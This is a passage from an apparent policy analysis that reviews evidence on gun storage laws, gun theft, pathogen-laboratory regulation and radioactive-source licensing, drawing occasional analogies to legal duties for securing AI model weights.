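Cable locks, which are cheaper and run through the gun to stop it firing, have had mixed results. In the Safety Check programme, doctors ask parents of young children about guns, briefly discuss storage and give them tools such as cable locks. *Study protocol for a type III hybrid effectiveness-implementation trial* reports that the programme doubled the odds of safe storage in a large trial, which would take a group from, say, 50% to 67%. Parents' reported use of cable locks rose by 10% in the group that received the programme and fell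 by 12% in the control group. The trial cannot separate the effect of the locks from that of the conversation.

Ketabchi, Gittelman and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of cable lock distribution on firearm securement*, compared counselling with and without cable locks at a children's emergency department in Cincinnati. They enrolled 200 gun-owning parents and other carers of children who had come for a mental health assessment. Everyone received counselling, and those who came on even-numbered dates also received two cable locks. A month later, 98.5% of the families given locks and 97.1% of the others said all their guns were locked.

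The locks appear to have added nothing, but this trial had little chance of finding a benefit. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of 30 percentage points, but between 82% and 90% of the families reported locking every gun before the trial began, so an improvement of that size was impossible. A third of the families did not answer the second survey, and the final difference between the groups was one household. The trial also cannot show that counselling caused the rise, because every family received it and parents whose child is in a crisis may lock up their guns anyway.

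Another emergency-department trial had a different result. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports that counselling with a cable lock improved storage more than counselling alone, according to what carers said seven days later. That is a short follow-up, and carers who had just accepted a free lock may have been reluctant to admit they were not using it.

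Lockboxes may work better. *Receptivity of providing firearm safety storage devices to parents* reports that the share of parents with every gun locked and unloaded rose from 39% to 76% within four weeks of receiving counselling and a free lockbox or trigger lock. The study was not a randomised trial, and only 121 of the 240 parents answered the second survey. If those who ignored the advice were also those who didn't reply, the real improvement was much smaller.

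The type of device probably explains some of the variation between programmes. Haag, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Firearm Storage Practices and Preferences Among Parents and Caregivers*, questioned 294 parents and other carers, mostly from two western states. Of those who owned a cable lock, 36% always used it, compared with 73% of those who owned a push-button lockbox. Respondents were willing to pay a median of $100 for a push-button box that cost $80 in shops. People who buy lockboxes may be more careful to begin with, but owners who want a gun for protection also have reason to prefer a lockbox, because a cable lock takes longer to remove.

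Beidas, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a Secure Firearm Storage Program in Pediatric Primary Care*, randomly assigned 30 clinics in Michigan and Colorado either to a prompt in the medical record that reminded doctors to discuss storage and offer a lock, or to the prompt plus practical help from a facilitator. *Pediatric Healthcare Worker Perspectives on Implementation of a Secure Firearm Storage Program* reports that, across 47,307 visits, doctors recorded doing both 22% of the time with the prompt alone and 49% of the time with the extra help. Facilitators spent an average of under nine hours on each clinic over the year, so a modest amount of help more than doubled how often clinics delivered the full programme. The trial did not measure whether parents changed how they stored guns at home.

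### Equipment compared with a legal threat

The Alaska cabinets improved gun storage far more than the surveys suggest any ordinary CAP law has done. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the laws, because families in trials agree to take part and get personal attention, while a law has to work on everyone, including people who would never join a trial. A national programme of free cabinets would reach fewer people and achieve less per home. The evidence for equipment is still better, because random assignment removes the differences between states that complicate every survey of the laws.

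The finding also matches part of the evidence on deaths. In Kivisto and colleagues' study of teenage suicide, rules that made dealers supply locks had a clearer link with fewer gun suicides than most rules that threatened owners with punishment. A government could both require safe storage by law and pay for the safes.

A system that lets approved staff work with a model but not copy its weights is the equivalent of a quick-opening safe. Researchers will probably look for ways around security controls they find too slow, much as gun owners leave cable locks unused.

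### Charges and sentences

Michigan provides the most detailed record of how prosecutors use a storage law. Everytown's *Holding Gun Owners Accountable* examined every accidental shooting by a child it found in press reports from 13 February 2024, when the state's law took effect, to the end of 2025. The 34 shootings killed four people and wounded 30. Prosecutors charged somebody under the storage law in at least 23 of them. Everytown found no press coverage of charging decisions for another eight, so the proportion that led to storage charges is between 68% and 91%.

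Prosecutors charged 28 people, most of them parents of the child who fired. By the end of January 2026, 22 had pleaded guilty or no contest and been convicted, judges had dismissed five cases, and one was still open. Of the 19 people whose sentences are known, 17 received probation, most often for two years, and some of them also went to jail. Two went to prison. One, a father whose criminal record barred him from having a gun, also pleaded no contest to child abuse and several weapons offences and received a total of 10.8 to 25 years. The other was a grandfather who had left a shotgun unsecured, and a six-year-old used it to kill a cousin.

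In one of the dismissed cases, the owner appears to have followed the law. A 13-year-old boy wounded himself with his mother's pistol, but he and his 19-year-old sister testified that the gun had been in a locked safe, which the sister had opened with a key. Prosecutors then dropped the charge. Owners who take the required precaution can therefore avoid punishment even if it fails, which gives them a reason to comply.

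A Michigan parent who leaves a gun loaded and unlocked is still unlikely to be prosecuted. Around 4.6 million American children, or about 6%, lived with a loaded, unlocked gun in 2021. If the same proportion applies in Michigan, some 130,000 children there live in perhaps 70,000 such households. Prosecutors brought storage charges over about 12 accidental shootings a year, so each household's yearly chance of being charged over one was roughly one in 6,000. Including charges from other cases, such as a child taking a gun to school, would raise the chance, but probably not by enough to worry many parents.

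Enforcement elsewhere has been less consistent. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, describes a 2017 USA Today investigation of 152 gun accidents involving children in 2015 and 2016. Prosecutors brought charges in 72 of them, or 47%. When the article appeared, 50 people had pleaded guilty or been convicted and 33 cases were unresolved, so no final conviction rate is available. The cases came from across the country, including states with no storage law, where prosecutors would have had to charge a different offence.

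Prosecutors told USA Today that they were reluctant to charge someone who had not fired the gun and might have just lost a child. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, told The Trace that juries find these cases hard because the defendant is often remorseful. She had a reputation for bringing them anyway, and more than a third of the shootings in Everytown's Michigan study happened in her county. Her willingness to prosecute, as well as the new law, may therefore help explain the state's high charging rate.

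Texas has had a gun storage law since 1995 but rarely uses it. An older Austin American-Statesman review of state records, reported by NBC DFW, counted more than 200 arrests and only 61 convictions since the law began. The offence is usually a misdemeanour, so prosecutors who want a serious penalty have little reason to charge it.

The best-known convictions were for manslaughter or murder, not for breaking storage laws. Jennifer and James Crumbley, whose son killed four students at a Michigan high school in 2021, are serving ten-year terms for involuntary manslaughter. In July 2026, a Georgia judge sentenced Colin Gray to 15 years, Brumback (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Father who gave gun to school shooter will spend years in prison*. Gray had given his son the rifle the boy used to kill two students and two teachers, and a jury found Gray guilty of second-degree murder and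 involuntary manslaughter.

RAND's *Will Charging the Parents of School Shooters Help Prevent School Shootings?* (2024), a commentary by Andrew Morral, notes that neither state had a CAP law in force at the time. Georgia does punish people who recklessly give a child a handgun, but Gray's gift was a rifle. Morral thinks such prosecutions might make some parents reconsider buying a gun for a child and might strengthen norms about responsible ownership. He also points out that the prosecutions come only after people have died.

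These trials received far more publicity than any probation sentence for an unlocked pistol, so they may have done more to make parents fear prosecution. But prosecutors showed that Gray had ignored warning signs about his son, and most owners with an unlocked gun see no such signs. The cases may frighten parents who are already worried about a child without affecting the half of owners who leave guns unlocked because they think they need no lock.

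### Michigan's fall from 25 shootings to 10

Accidental shootings by children in Michigan fell from 25 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, the first full year of the law. Everytown calls this encouraging but lists other possible explanations, and the 60% drop is weaker evidence than it seems.

Michigan has averaged 16 of these shootings a year since 2015. It had 25 in 2024, the worst year on record, and 10 in 2025. The year after an unusually bad one is likely to be closer to the average, because bad luck seldom recurs. A return to 16 would have been a 36% fall even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The 2025 figure is only six below the average, and if the long-run rate had stayed at 16, chance alone would produce a year with 10 or fewer about once every 13 years.

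The result also depends on which years are compared. The law took effect in February 2024, and 24 of that year's record 25 shootings happened afterwards. The average for 2024 and 2025 is 17.5 shootings, slightly more than usual. Owners may have needed time to hear about the law, which would justify giving more weight to 2025, but one good year is not enough to tell a delayed effect from luck. Everytown's count also depends on newspapers, which may report fewer of these accidents once they are no longer a novelty.

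Several more years at around 10, with no similar fall in neighbouring states, would be much better evidence.

### Why deaths fell where storage seems hardly to have changed

Azad and colleagues found a 13% fall in children's gun deaths, and the earlier arithmetic for shootings by children gives a rough test of that figure. In that arithmetic, 54 of every 100 homes with guns leave them unsecured, and about nine of those 54 would have to start locking up their guns to cause the fall.

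Judging from the margins of error that Rowhani-Rahbar and colleagues report, the 2019 survey's comparison between owners in the two groups of states should be accurate to within about four or five percentage points. The survey would probably have detected a real difference of nine points, but the analysis of storage found none. It could easily have missed a difference of four points, which by the same arithmetic would lower deaths by between 5% and 6%. The lack of a detected difference is therefore hard to reconcile with the larger estimates of lives saved, but much less so with the small ones.

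Surveys may overstate safe storage, because people may claim to lock up guns that they leave in a drawer. If owners exaggerate equally everywhere, this hides only part of a true difference between states. For example, if a fifth of careless owners in every state falsely said that their guns were locked, a real gap of ten percentage points would appear as eight. Owners in states with a storage law have more reason to lie, since the truth could mean admitting to an offence, and their lies would make the laws look more effective than they are. Sokol, Mueller-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and testing the predictive validity of household firearm storage measures*, note that researchers have little evidence about the best way to measure a change in storage, so some real improvements may go unrecorded.

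A better defence of the mortality studies is that they follow states over time, while the storage surveys do not. If the share of owners who locked up their guns rose from 40% to 50% after a state passed a law, a later survey would show that state doing no better than a neighbour where the share had always been 50%. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and children at home removes only some of these differences between states. The surveys could therefore miss a real effect, but only if states that pass storage laws started with unusually careless owners, and there is no particular reason to think they did.

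Another possibility is that a few dangerous households started locking up their guns. If one home in ten keeps a gun loaded and unlocked, and those homes account for half of all deaths, a law that made a fifth of them lock up would lower deaths by more than 8% but raise the survey figure for locking by only two points. Lu and Berg's result fits this idea, because a difference of under five points was a large share of the homes with a loaded, unlocked gun.

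Other evidence suggests that the riskiest owners are the least likely to comply. Oliphant and colleagues found safer storage under CAP laws only in the least vulnerable counties. At least three of the 28 people charged in Michigan had previous convictions that barred them from owning a gun. In at least four cases, adults had been using alcohol or drugs, or police found drugs at the scene. People in these circumstances are unlikely to obey a new storage law. This evidence gives some support to Lott and Whitley's objection that careless owners ignore storage laws.

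Laws might also work through norms, even if most owners don't know about them. A doctor may begin to ask about guns, or a dealer may put a safe next to the till. But if this led people to lock up their guns, the surveys should still detect it, whatever the owners believed about the law. Norms better explain changes that a survey of gun owners would miss. For example, a parent who decides not to buy a gun, or sells theirs after a child is born, would not be in the sample. Nobody seems to have measured how often CAP laws have this effect.

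The remaining explanation is that something else lowered deaths in the states that passed these laws, and *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide* supports it. The correction based on teenage suicides without a gun left a fall in teenage gun suicide of about 5%. A second correction, based on adult gun suicide, left a fall of 8%, with a range from an 18% fall to a 3% rise. The researchers note that estimates of this size are consistent with the surveys of gun storage and of owners' knowledge.

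Ordinary child access prevention (CAP) laws probably make a small difference to storage, and the larger estimates of lives saved probably include improvements that would have happened anyway. The evidence is better that the strictest laws changed behaviour, since Oliphant and colleagues found a difference in storage under them. But even after a correction for deaths not involving guns, accidental gun deaths of children were about 52% lower under those laws. An effect of that size would require about 37 of the 54 unsecured homes to start securing their guns, far more than any survey has found.

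Much of this uncertainty exists because nobody recorded how owners stored their guns before the laws took effect. A government that imposes a duty to secure model weights could avoid this problem by having inspectors assess each holder's security before the duty takes effect and again a year or two later.

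## Theft surveys and police data: how stolen guns leave their owners

Private gun owners in the United States report about 200,000 stolen guns to police each year. Owners who keep a gun loaded and unlocked are more likely to have had one stolen, but no peer-reviewed study appears to have tested whether storage laws reduce theft. Most gun thieves seem to take guns they happen to find, and a lock can often stop them. Others set out to steal guns, and a lock is less of an obstacle to them.

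### Owners who have lost a gun

Hemenway, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024*, asked about 4,000 gun owners whether anyone had stolen a gun from them in the past five years. 47 owners said yes, which is 1.4% after weighting to match the population (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 1.8%), or about a million people. Of the most recent thefts, 60% happened in the owner's home and 15% in the owner's car, with the rest in places such as a bar or a friend's house. Victims reported 68% of the thefts to the police, and 28% had got at least one gun back.

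An earlier survey of 1,604 owners by Hemenway, Azrael and Miller (2017), in *Whose guns are stolen?*, found a higher rate of theft, 2.4% over five years, but a similar pattern by type of storage:

| How the owner stores guns at home | Had a gun stolen, 2015 survey | Had a gun stolen, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| At least one gun loaded and unlocked | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Anything in between | 2.1% | 1.3% |
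| Every gun locked and unloaded | 1.0% | 0.6% |

In the 2024 survey, owners in the top row had 3.6 times the odds of theft of those in the bottom row, who locked and unloaded every gun. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 9.6, so the true difference could be small or very large. By a rough calculation from the percentages, only about six of the 47 victims were in the bottom row. Three more victims in that row would have lowered the odds ratio to about 2.5.

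The second survey makes it less likely that chance produced the pattern, but more interviews would not solve the other problems. In both surveys, people reported how they store their guns now, not how they stored the stolen gun when it was taken. Some victims may have bought a safe after the theft, which would hide some of the benefit of locking. Others may have started sleeping with a loaded pistol nearby for fear of a second burglary, which would make loaded guns look riskier than they are.

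Owners who leave guns loaded and unlocked probably also differ from other owners in ways that expose them to theft. People who had carried a handgun in the past month had 3.9 times the odds of a theft, and people who stored a gun in their car had 3.6 times the odds. Someone who carries a gun every day may well leave it loaded and unlocked at home, but have it stolen from the car. The survey would link that theft to storage at home, although a lock there would not have prevented it. Hemenway and colleagues did not adjust the odds for such overlaps, and they say their results do not show that thieves took guns because they were unlocked.

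Because gun thefts are rare, a few careless answers can also distort the estimate. If one owner in 200 wrongly answered yes, perhaps thinking of a theft seven years ago, about 20 of the 47 cases would be false. But the survey's total is consistent with police records, which suggests that the problem is not that severe.

Even if locking explained the whole difference between the rows, an ordinary storage law might not prevent many thefts. If a law moved four owners in every 100 from the top row to the bottom, a change that the surveys of gun storage could easily have missed, thefts would fall by about 5%.

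### What the police record

The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) compiles police reports nationwide. ATF's *Firearm Thefts and Losses Updates and New Analysis* counts 1,062,970 guns reported stolen from 2019 to 2023. Thieves took 95% of them from private owners, 3% from licensed gun businesses, and 2% from shippers. Thefts from private owners averaged about 203,000 guns and 168,000 incidents a year. The 2024 survey implies about 200,000 victims a year and, at a reporting rate of 68%, about 136,000 police reports, which roughly agrees with ATF's 168,000 incidents.

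The 5% figure for businesses and shipments is probably too high as a share of all thefts, because dealers must report a missing gun to ATF within 48 hours of discovering the loss, while most states don't require private owners to report thefts. If private owners report 68% of thefts, the true share is closer to 3%.

*Trends in Gun Theft* (Azrael and Parker, 2025) uses more detailed records from 2,098 police agencies, which cover about a quarter of the population. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate of gun theft from vehicles rose by 31%, while the rate of gun theft in burglaries fell by 40%. By 2022, about 40% of gun thefts were from vehicles and only 14% were in burglaries. These figures and the survey's finding that most thefts happened at home can both be true, because police record a theft from a car in the driveway as both a theft from a vehicle and a theft at a residence.

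By subtraction, roughly a fifth of the thefts in 2022 happened at a residence but were neither burglaries nor thefts from a vehicle. Burglary requires unlawful entry, so many of these thieves were probably relatives, guests or workers whom the owner had let in. A modest lock may work best against such people, because they have little time alone and would raise suspicion if they carried a drill.

Cars are a growing weak point in gun storage. Testa, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence, correlates, and patterns of leaving firearms unattended in vehicles*, surveyed 1,856 owners and found that 27% at least occasionally left a gun in an unattended vehicle. Only a fifth of those owners used a device made for storing guns. A larger share used the centre console, and others used the glovebox. Owners most often ranked legal restrictions on carrying guns in certain places, such as a workplace,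 as their main reason. Rules that keep guns out of a building can therefore lead owners to leave them in cars, where they are easier to steal.

Owners in the states with the strongest gun laws left guns in vehicles less often than owners in the states with the weakest, though the two groups may differ in other ways. People who had previously had a gun stolen had 2.5 times the odds of leaving guns in vehicles more often. Either most people do not become careful after a theft, or the jobs and habits that led to the first theft continue.

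### Gun dealers as professional holders

Licensed gun businesses resemble AI companies more than households do. In 2023 they had 5.6 thefts per 1,000 licensees, about twice the yearly rate among private owners in the 2024 survey, and lost almost seven guns per theft on average. Their large stocks of guns attract thieves, which probably outweighs any extra security they have.

According to ATF's theft and loss report for 2025, burglars took 1,748 guns from dealers, down from 4,389 the year before. Guns stolen from dealers without a break-in or force rose from 770 to 1,338. Most of that increase came from cases with possible employee involvement, which rose from 74 guns to 466. There were only 22 such cases in 2025, averaging about 21 guns each, while people who walked or ran out with a gun took little more than one each. A few large cases may account for the jump, but someone with keys and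 time can clearly take far more guns than a shoplifter can.

The gun industry's trade association, NSSF, runs a programme with ATF that advises dealers on security, and credits it with making communities safer. The fall in burglaries is consistent with that claim but does not prove it. The number of guns stolen in burglaries also fell sharply from 2020 to 2021, but then rose by more than half over the next two years. Nobody has compared dealers who took the advice with similar dealers who did not.

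In 2025, dealers also reported 7,220 guns as lost, more than twice as many as thieves were known to have taken. A gun counts as lost when the dealer's records show it arriving but nobody can say where it went. Some losses are clerical errors and some are probably thefts that nobody noticed. Loss reports fell in 2020 and 2021, when ATF carried out fewer inspections, and ATF notes that dealers are less likely to report a loss if no inspector comes. A regulator that relied on AI companies to report missing copies of model weights could also expect fewer reports when it carried out fewer inspections, and a stock check would not reveal that a file had been copied.

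### How many crime guns were once stolen

A minority of the guns used in crime are stolen, though nobody knows the exact share. In *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023) searched reports of stolen guns for 381,213 guns that police in the state had recovered in connection with crimes. About 8% had a theft report. The true share must be higher, because some owners never report a theft and the state's files are unlikely to cover thefts in other states. If owners reported 68% of thefts, the share would be about 12%, not counting any guns stolen in other states.

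Most stolen guns never turn up in California's records of crime guns, but a stolen gun is still a much greater danger than an ordinary one. Robinson, McCort and colleagues (2024), in *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, followed 4.3 million handguns sold in the state and found that those reported lost or stolen were more likely to be recovered in crimes. During the twelve years of the study, police recovered 15% of the stolen guns in crimes, compared with fewer than 1% of all the handguns.

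In a 2016 national survey of prisoners who had a gun during their offence, cited by Laqueur and colleagues, 6% said they had stolen it. Another 43% said they got it on the illicit market, 25% from family or friends or as a gift, and 7% from a licensed dealer under their own name. Many of the illicit-market guns may have been stolen earlier by somebody else. If a quarter of them were, theft would account for about 17% of the prisoners' guns.

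Police tracing cannot settle how guns leave their owners, because an ordinary trace follows a gun's serial number only from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer. If a man buys a pistol in 2005, a burglar steals it in 2015, two people resell it, and police find it at a shooting in 2020, the trace shows only the 2005 sale. California also records later legal sales, but *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, which uses those records, notes that they miss illegal transfers after the last legal sale and all guns that police never recover.

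Straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone else, probably supplies more guns to traffickers than theft does. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* cites ATF investigations in which straw purchases and unlicensed dealing accounted for more than half of trafficked guns. These investigations are not a random sample, since agents are more likely to open a case on someone who buys 40 pistols than on a burglar who sells one. Even so, ATF has concluded that most crime guns do not come directly from theft. It seems fair to guess that between a tenth and a quarter of crime guns were stolen at some point. Perfect storage could not reduce gun crime by more than that share.

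Preventing gun theft would probably reduce gun crime by less than the number of stolen guns used in crimes implies, because buyers have other sources. "Ghost guns", which people assemble at home from parts and which have no serial number, entered California's criminal market around 2015 and made up about 20% of recovered crime guns by 2021. Over the same years, the share of guns from violent crimes with a theft report fell from 6% or 7% to just under 4%. Laqueur and colleagues suggest that criminals are switching from stolen guns to ghost guns. Ghost guns are less common nationally, at 4% of traced crime guns between 2017 and 2023.

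### Whether storage laws reduce theft

The Trace reported in 2017 that the four states with some form of safe-storage law had gun theft rates well below the national average. Philip Cook, who researches gun markets, told the outlet that a link between the laws and lower theft was "just common sense". He may be right, but the comparison between states is very weak evidence for it. In the ATF figures, owners in Mississippi reported 180 stolen guns a year per 100,000 residents, about 37 times the rate in Massachusetts. In the 2024 survey, the most careless owners had only about four times the theft rate of the most careful. Even if every owner in Mississippi were careless and every owner in Massachusetts careful, storage could explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it must come from differences in gun ownership, gun carrying, other crime, and how often owners report thefts.

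The only statistical study of whether child access prevention (CAP) laws reduce gun theft seems to be an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, which no journal has reviewed. Brew (2024), in *A Two-Stage Analysis Considering Gun Theft & Overall Crime*, compared 47 states from 1999 to 2021 and concluded that CAP laws substantially reduce theft, with the strictest laws having the clearest effect. Only four states changed their laws during the period, too few for an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison. Brew therefore tested whether theft rises less in states with a CAP law after a surge in gun buying, measuring the surge by background checks on handgun buyers and theft by the dollar value of stolen guns.

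In states without the strictest type of law, 10% more checks were associated with about 1% more stolen property in the form of guns, compared with about 1% less in states with such a law. Brew concedes that the second figure is probably exaggerated, since it is hard to see why more guns would mean fewer gun thefts.

A bigger problem is that the thesis measures how theft responds to gun sales, and a law can weaken that response without lowering the total. Brew's equation for the strictest laws also includes a separate term for the law itself, which he sets aside as having no useful interpretation. Putting the two terms together gives the law's whole effect:

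change in log(value of stolen guns) = 2.69 − 0.206 × log(handgun checks per year)

The equation implies that the law reduces theft only in states with more than about 470,000 checks a year. At the average in his data, 168,000 checks, it implies that the law raises the value of stolen guns by about 24%, which isn't credible either. There were too few changes in the law to estimate the separate term reliably, so the data cannot show whether the laws reduce theft.

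The question therefore remains open, even though CAP laws have shown no clear effect on adult gun homicide. Researchers now have better data, because several states have recently passed or tightened storage laws and police increasingly record where each theft happened. If thefts from homes fell after a new law, researchers could check whether thefts from cars fell too, since a home storage law should not affect those.

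### Laws that require owners to report a theft

Federal law does not require private owners to report a stolen gun. *Keeping Firearms Out of the Wrong Hands* (Burch, Clouse and Pietenpol, 2024), a study for the National Policing Institute, counted 15 states and Washington, DC, that required it at the end of 2023. Everytown's *Report Lost and Stolen Guns* counts 17 states, including Washington State, where reporting is not required but doing so within five days protects an owner from criminal liability for what the thief does. Deadlines range from immediately to seven days. Colorado's fine for a first offence is $25, while in Oregon a first offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail.

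Giffords says that laws requiring owners to report stolen guns deter trafficking and straw purchases and help police return guns to their owners. Without such a law, a straw buyer whose gun turns up at a murder can say that it was stolen and he never reported it. Under the law, he must either report a false theft at the time, which looks suspicious if he does it often, or admit to breaking the law.

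Two studies support this reasoning. Daniel Webster and colleagues (2013) used ATF traces to count guns sold in one state and recovered after a crime in another. After adjusting for gun ownership and for the laws of neighbouring states, they found about 30% less of this movement out of states with a reporting law. Leo Kahane (2012) found 46% less using a gravity model, a method borrowed from research on trade. Such a model assumes that the flow between two places grows with their size and shrinks with the distance between them:

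expected flow from A to B = constant × (size of A × size of B) ÷ distance^k

The researcher estimates k from the data and then asks whether fewer guns than expected leave states with a given law.

Neither figure shows that reporting laws prevent 30% or 46% of trafficking. States with these laws also tend to license buyers, regulate dealers strictly and punish straw purchases, and Webster's team found that several of those laws were also associated with lower exports. Traffickers may also respond by buying in the next state, which would lower one state's exports without reducing the supply. Of the stolen guns that police recover, 92% are found in the state where they were stolen, so a measure of movement between states misses most of them. A 2023 RAND review found no study of reporting laws good enough to support a conclusion about any of the outcomes it covered.

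Burch and colleagues interviewed police leaders and investigators and held a focus group with officers from five local agencies. Several agencies investigated reported thefts little or not at all unless they were part of a more serious crime, such as a robbery. One officer called the laws "feel-good legislation". Others disliked the idea of fining a burglary victim who had missed a deadline and doubted that the laws would deter a straw buyer. The group was small, and officers can misjudge the overall pattern. Two said that the stolen guns they recovered usually came from other states, which is true of some cities but not of the country. The officers' doubts still matter, because police who think a law is pointless are unlikely to enforce it.

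Reminding gun owners to report thefts may increase reporting more than a small fine would. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, officials wrote to some gun buyers during the waiting period, reminding them to report any theft or sale. Those buyers later reported 18 guns stolen per 1,000, more than twice the rate among buyers who got no letter. The letter almost certainly affected reporting rather than theft itself. Some of the reports probably came from honest victims and others from straw buyers hiding that they had passed the guns on, but the researchers could not distinguish between them. Burch and colleagues, who describe the trial, recommend protecting owners who report promptly from later lawsuits over the stolen gun. Similar protection might persuade an AI company to disclose a break-in that it would prefer to hide.

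### Opportunistic and targeted theft

Hemenway and colleagues cite studies of criminals suggesting that most gun theft is opportunistic: the thief is looking for anything worth selling, not specifically for guns, and takes a gun because it is there. The police data are largely consistent with this. Most incidents involve a single gun, and thefts peak in summer, as other property crime does. Even in 2022, only 9% of thefts from vehicles produced a gun, so most of these thieves could not have known they would find one.

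That share had risen from about 6% in 2018, and in Detroit, Memphis and Milwaukee it was above 20%. Azrael and Parker take the rise as a sign that thieves may increasingly target parked cars for guns. It could equally mean that more drivers keep a gun in the car, since Americans bought guns in record numbers in 2020. Both may be true, and if thieves learn that one car in five holds a pistol, those who now find guns by chance will start breaking into cars to look for them.

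Storage duties plausibly reduce opportunistic theft. A burglar with five minutes in a house will usually leave a bolted safe and take the laptop. Little of this theft shifts to other houses, because the burglar never needed a gun. A cable lock prevents much less theft, since he can carry off the gun and cut the cable at home.

A targeted thief brings tools and picks the place that holds the most guns. In 2024 and 2025, burglars drove vehicles into gun shops 99 times and took about 16 guns each time. The ordinary household precautions that satisfy most CAP laws would not stop these thieves, and stronger security at one shop may only send them to a less secure one. A dishonest employee already has access, so frequent stock checks and a rule that nobody opens the store alone would do more to stop him than better locks.

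Most thieves of model weights will target them deliberately, though a careless company could leave a copy where an opportunistic hacker finds it. A duty to take only basic precautions, comparable to keeping a gun in a locked drawer, would protect against opportunistic hackers but do little to prevent targeted theft.

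## Audits of organisations that must guard pathogens, radioactive sources and personal data

Laboratories, hospitals and large companies resemble AI developers more than gun-owning households do, and some have a legal duty to guard dangerous pathogens, radioactive materials or personal data. Researchers seem to have estimated how such duties affect crime only for personal data, and their estimates range from no effect to a reduction of about a tenth. For pathogens and radioactive materials, public records show how well organisations follow the rules and whether undercover investigators can get around them, but not whether the rules have prevented an attack.

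### Registration, vetting and inspection of pathogen laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates US organisations that hold "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and an agency of the agriculture department run it. An organisation must register before it can hold a listed agent. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access, inspectors visit the laboratories, and the organisation must report any theft, loss or release. (A release includes an accident that may have exposed a worker.) About half of the organisations hold agents in Tier 1, the group with the greatest risk of misuse, and must follow stricter rules.

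In 2024 the programme covered 230 organisations, more than a third of them academic, and carried out 196 inspections. It had active clearances for 8,902 people and denied access to 18. Officials passed 14 security matters to the FBI but did not suspend or revoke any registration.

Organisations reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases that year. One of the lost items was found, and the other eight losses were errors in the records, with no material missing. None of the releases made anyone ill or spread beyond a laboratory. The figures for 2019, published by the conservative legal group Judicial Watch, were similar, with no thefts, 13 losses and 219 releases.

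Hundreds of release reports suggest that laboratories disclose embarrassing accidents, which makes it more believable that the absence of reported thefts reflects an absence of thefts. But an accident usually has a witness who may need treatment, such as a worker with a torn glove, while a careful thief leaves nobody with a reason to file a report.

### The insider behind the anthrax letters

The Federal Select Agent Program took its present form after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Earlier federal rules had mainly covered laboratories that shipped or received dangerous pathogens. In 2002 Congress extended them to anyone who possessed a listed agent. The same legislation requires a yearly report of thefts, losses and releases, according to the programme's *Report to Congress* (2021).

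The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, better locks would not have stopped him, because he needed access to anthrax for his job. A stock check would probably have missed the theft too. Bacteria multiply, so a thief can take some without leaving the stock short, just as a thief can copy model weights without removing the originals.

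Vetting might have worked better, but only if it had been thorough. After Ivins's death, a panel of behavioural experts studied his medical records and concluded that they contained enough to disqualify him from a clearance. In its routine check, the FBI looks mainly for formal bars, such as a serious conviction, and in 2024 officials rejected only about one person for every 500 with an active clearance. The check may also deter people who expect to fail it. Employers must now assess whether people are suitable before giving them access to Tier 1 agents, and keep monitoring them afterwards. An AI company could do the same for the few employees who can copy its weights. It could also require two people to approve any copy, which does not depend on judging anyone's character correctly.

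### Why years without a theft prove little

No reported thefts in a year is what a successful programme would produce, but an unnecessary one might produce the same figure. If thefts happen at random at an average of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

e^(−rT)

There were no thefts in 2019 or 2024. If thefts averaged 1.5 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in two years, so by the usual statistical standard this record rules out only averages above 1.5 a year.

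It is even harder to tell whether the rules made a difference. Suppose they halved the rate from one theft a decade to one every two decades. The chance of a decade without a theft would then be 61% with the rules and 37% without them. Someone who initially thought the rules were equally likely to have worked or done nothing should put the chance that they worked at only 62% after ten years without a theft. It would take about thirty years without a theft to rule out a rate of one a decade.

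There is also no good earlier figure for comparison, because before 2002 nobody had a full list of the laboratories that held these agents. The programme has published statistics only since CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016). Some of them measure the regulator's efficiency. In 2025, for example, the programme issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days. Prompt reports help laboratories fix problems sooner, but this figure doesn't measure whether the inspectors looked for the right things.

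### Undercover tests of radioactive-source licensing

A regulator that can't learn from real thefts can test security by having someone attempt one, or something similar. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has run several such tests with radioactive materials. Hospitals and factories use these materials, but someone could also scatter them with explosives in a "dirty bomb".

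The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or a state that has an agreement with it, licenses users of radioactive sources. According to the NRC, security requirements depend on the risk posed by the quantity of material. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reports that the international scale defines category 1 as at least 1,000 times the amount that can permanently injure a person, category 2 as between 10 and 1,000 times that amount, and category 3 as less than 10 times. The strictest rules apply to the top two categories. Regulators verify the buyer's licence and track each source in a national database, and the holder must vet anyone with unescorted access and be able to detect intruders.

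GAO's investigators have repeatedly got past the licensing system:

- In 2007, PBS (2007) reported, the NRC gave a licence to a company that did not exist, and the investigators could have gone on to obtain enough material for a dirty bomb that would contaminate a city block.
- In a test published in 2016, the controls worked in two cases out of three. In the third, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’*, GAO obtained a licence and sellers agreed to supply a category 2 quantity.
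- In 2022, GAO succeeded in buying category 3 material. The NRC replied that the public was never in danger, because GAO kept the material under control throughout.

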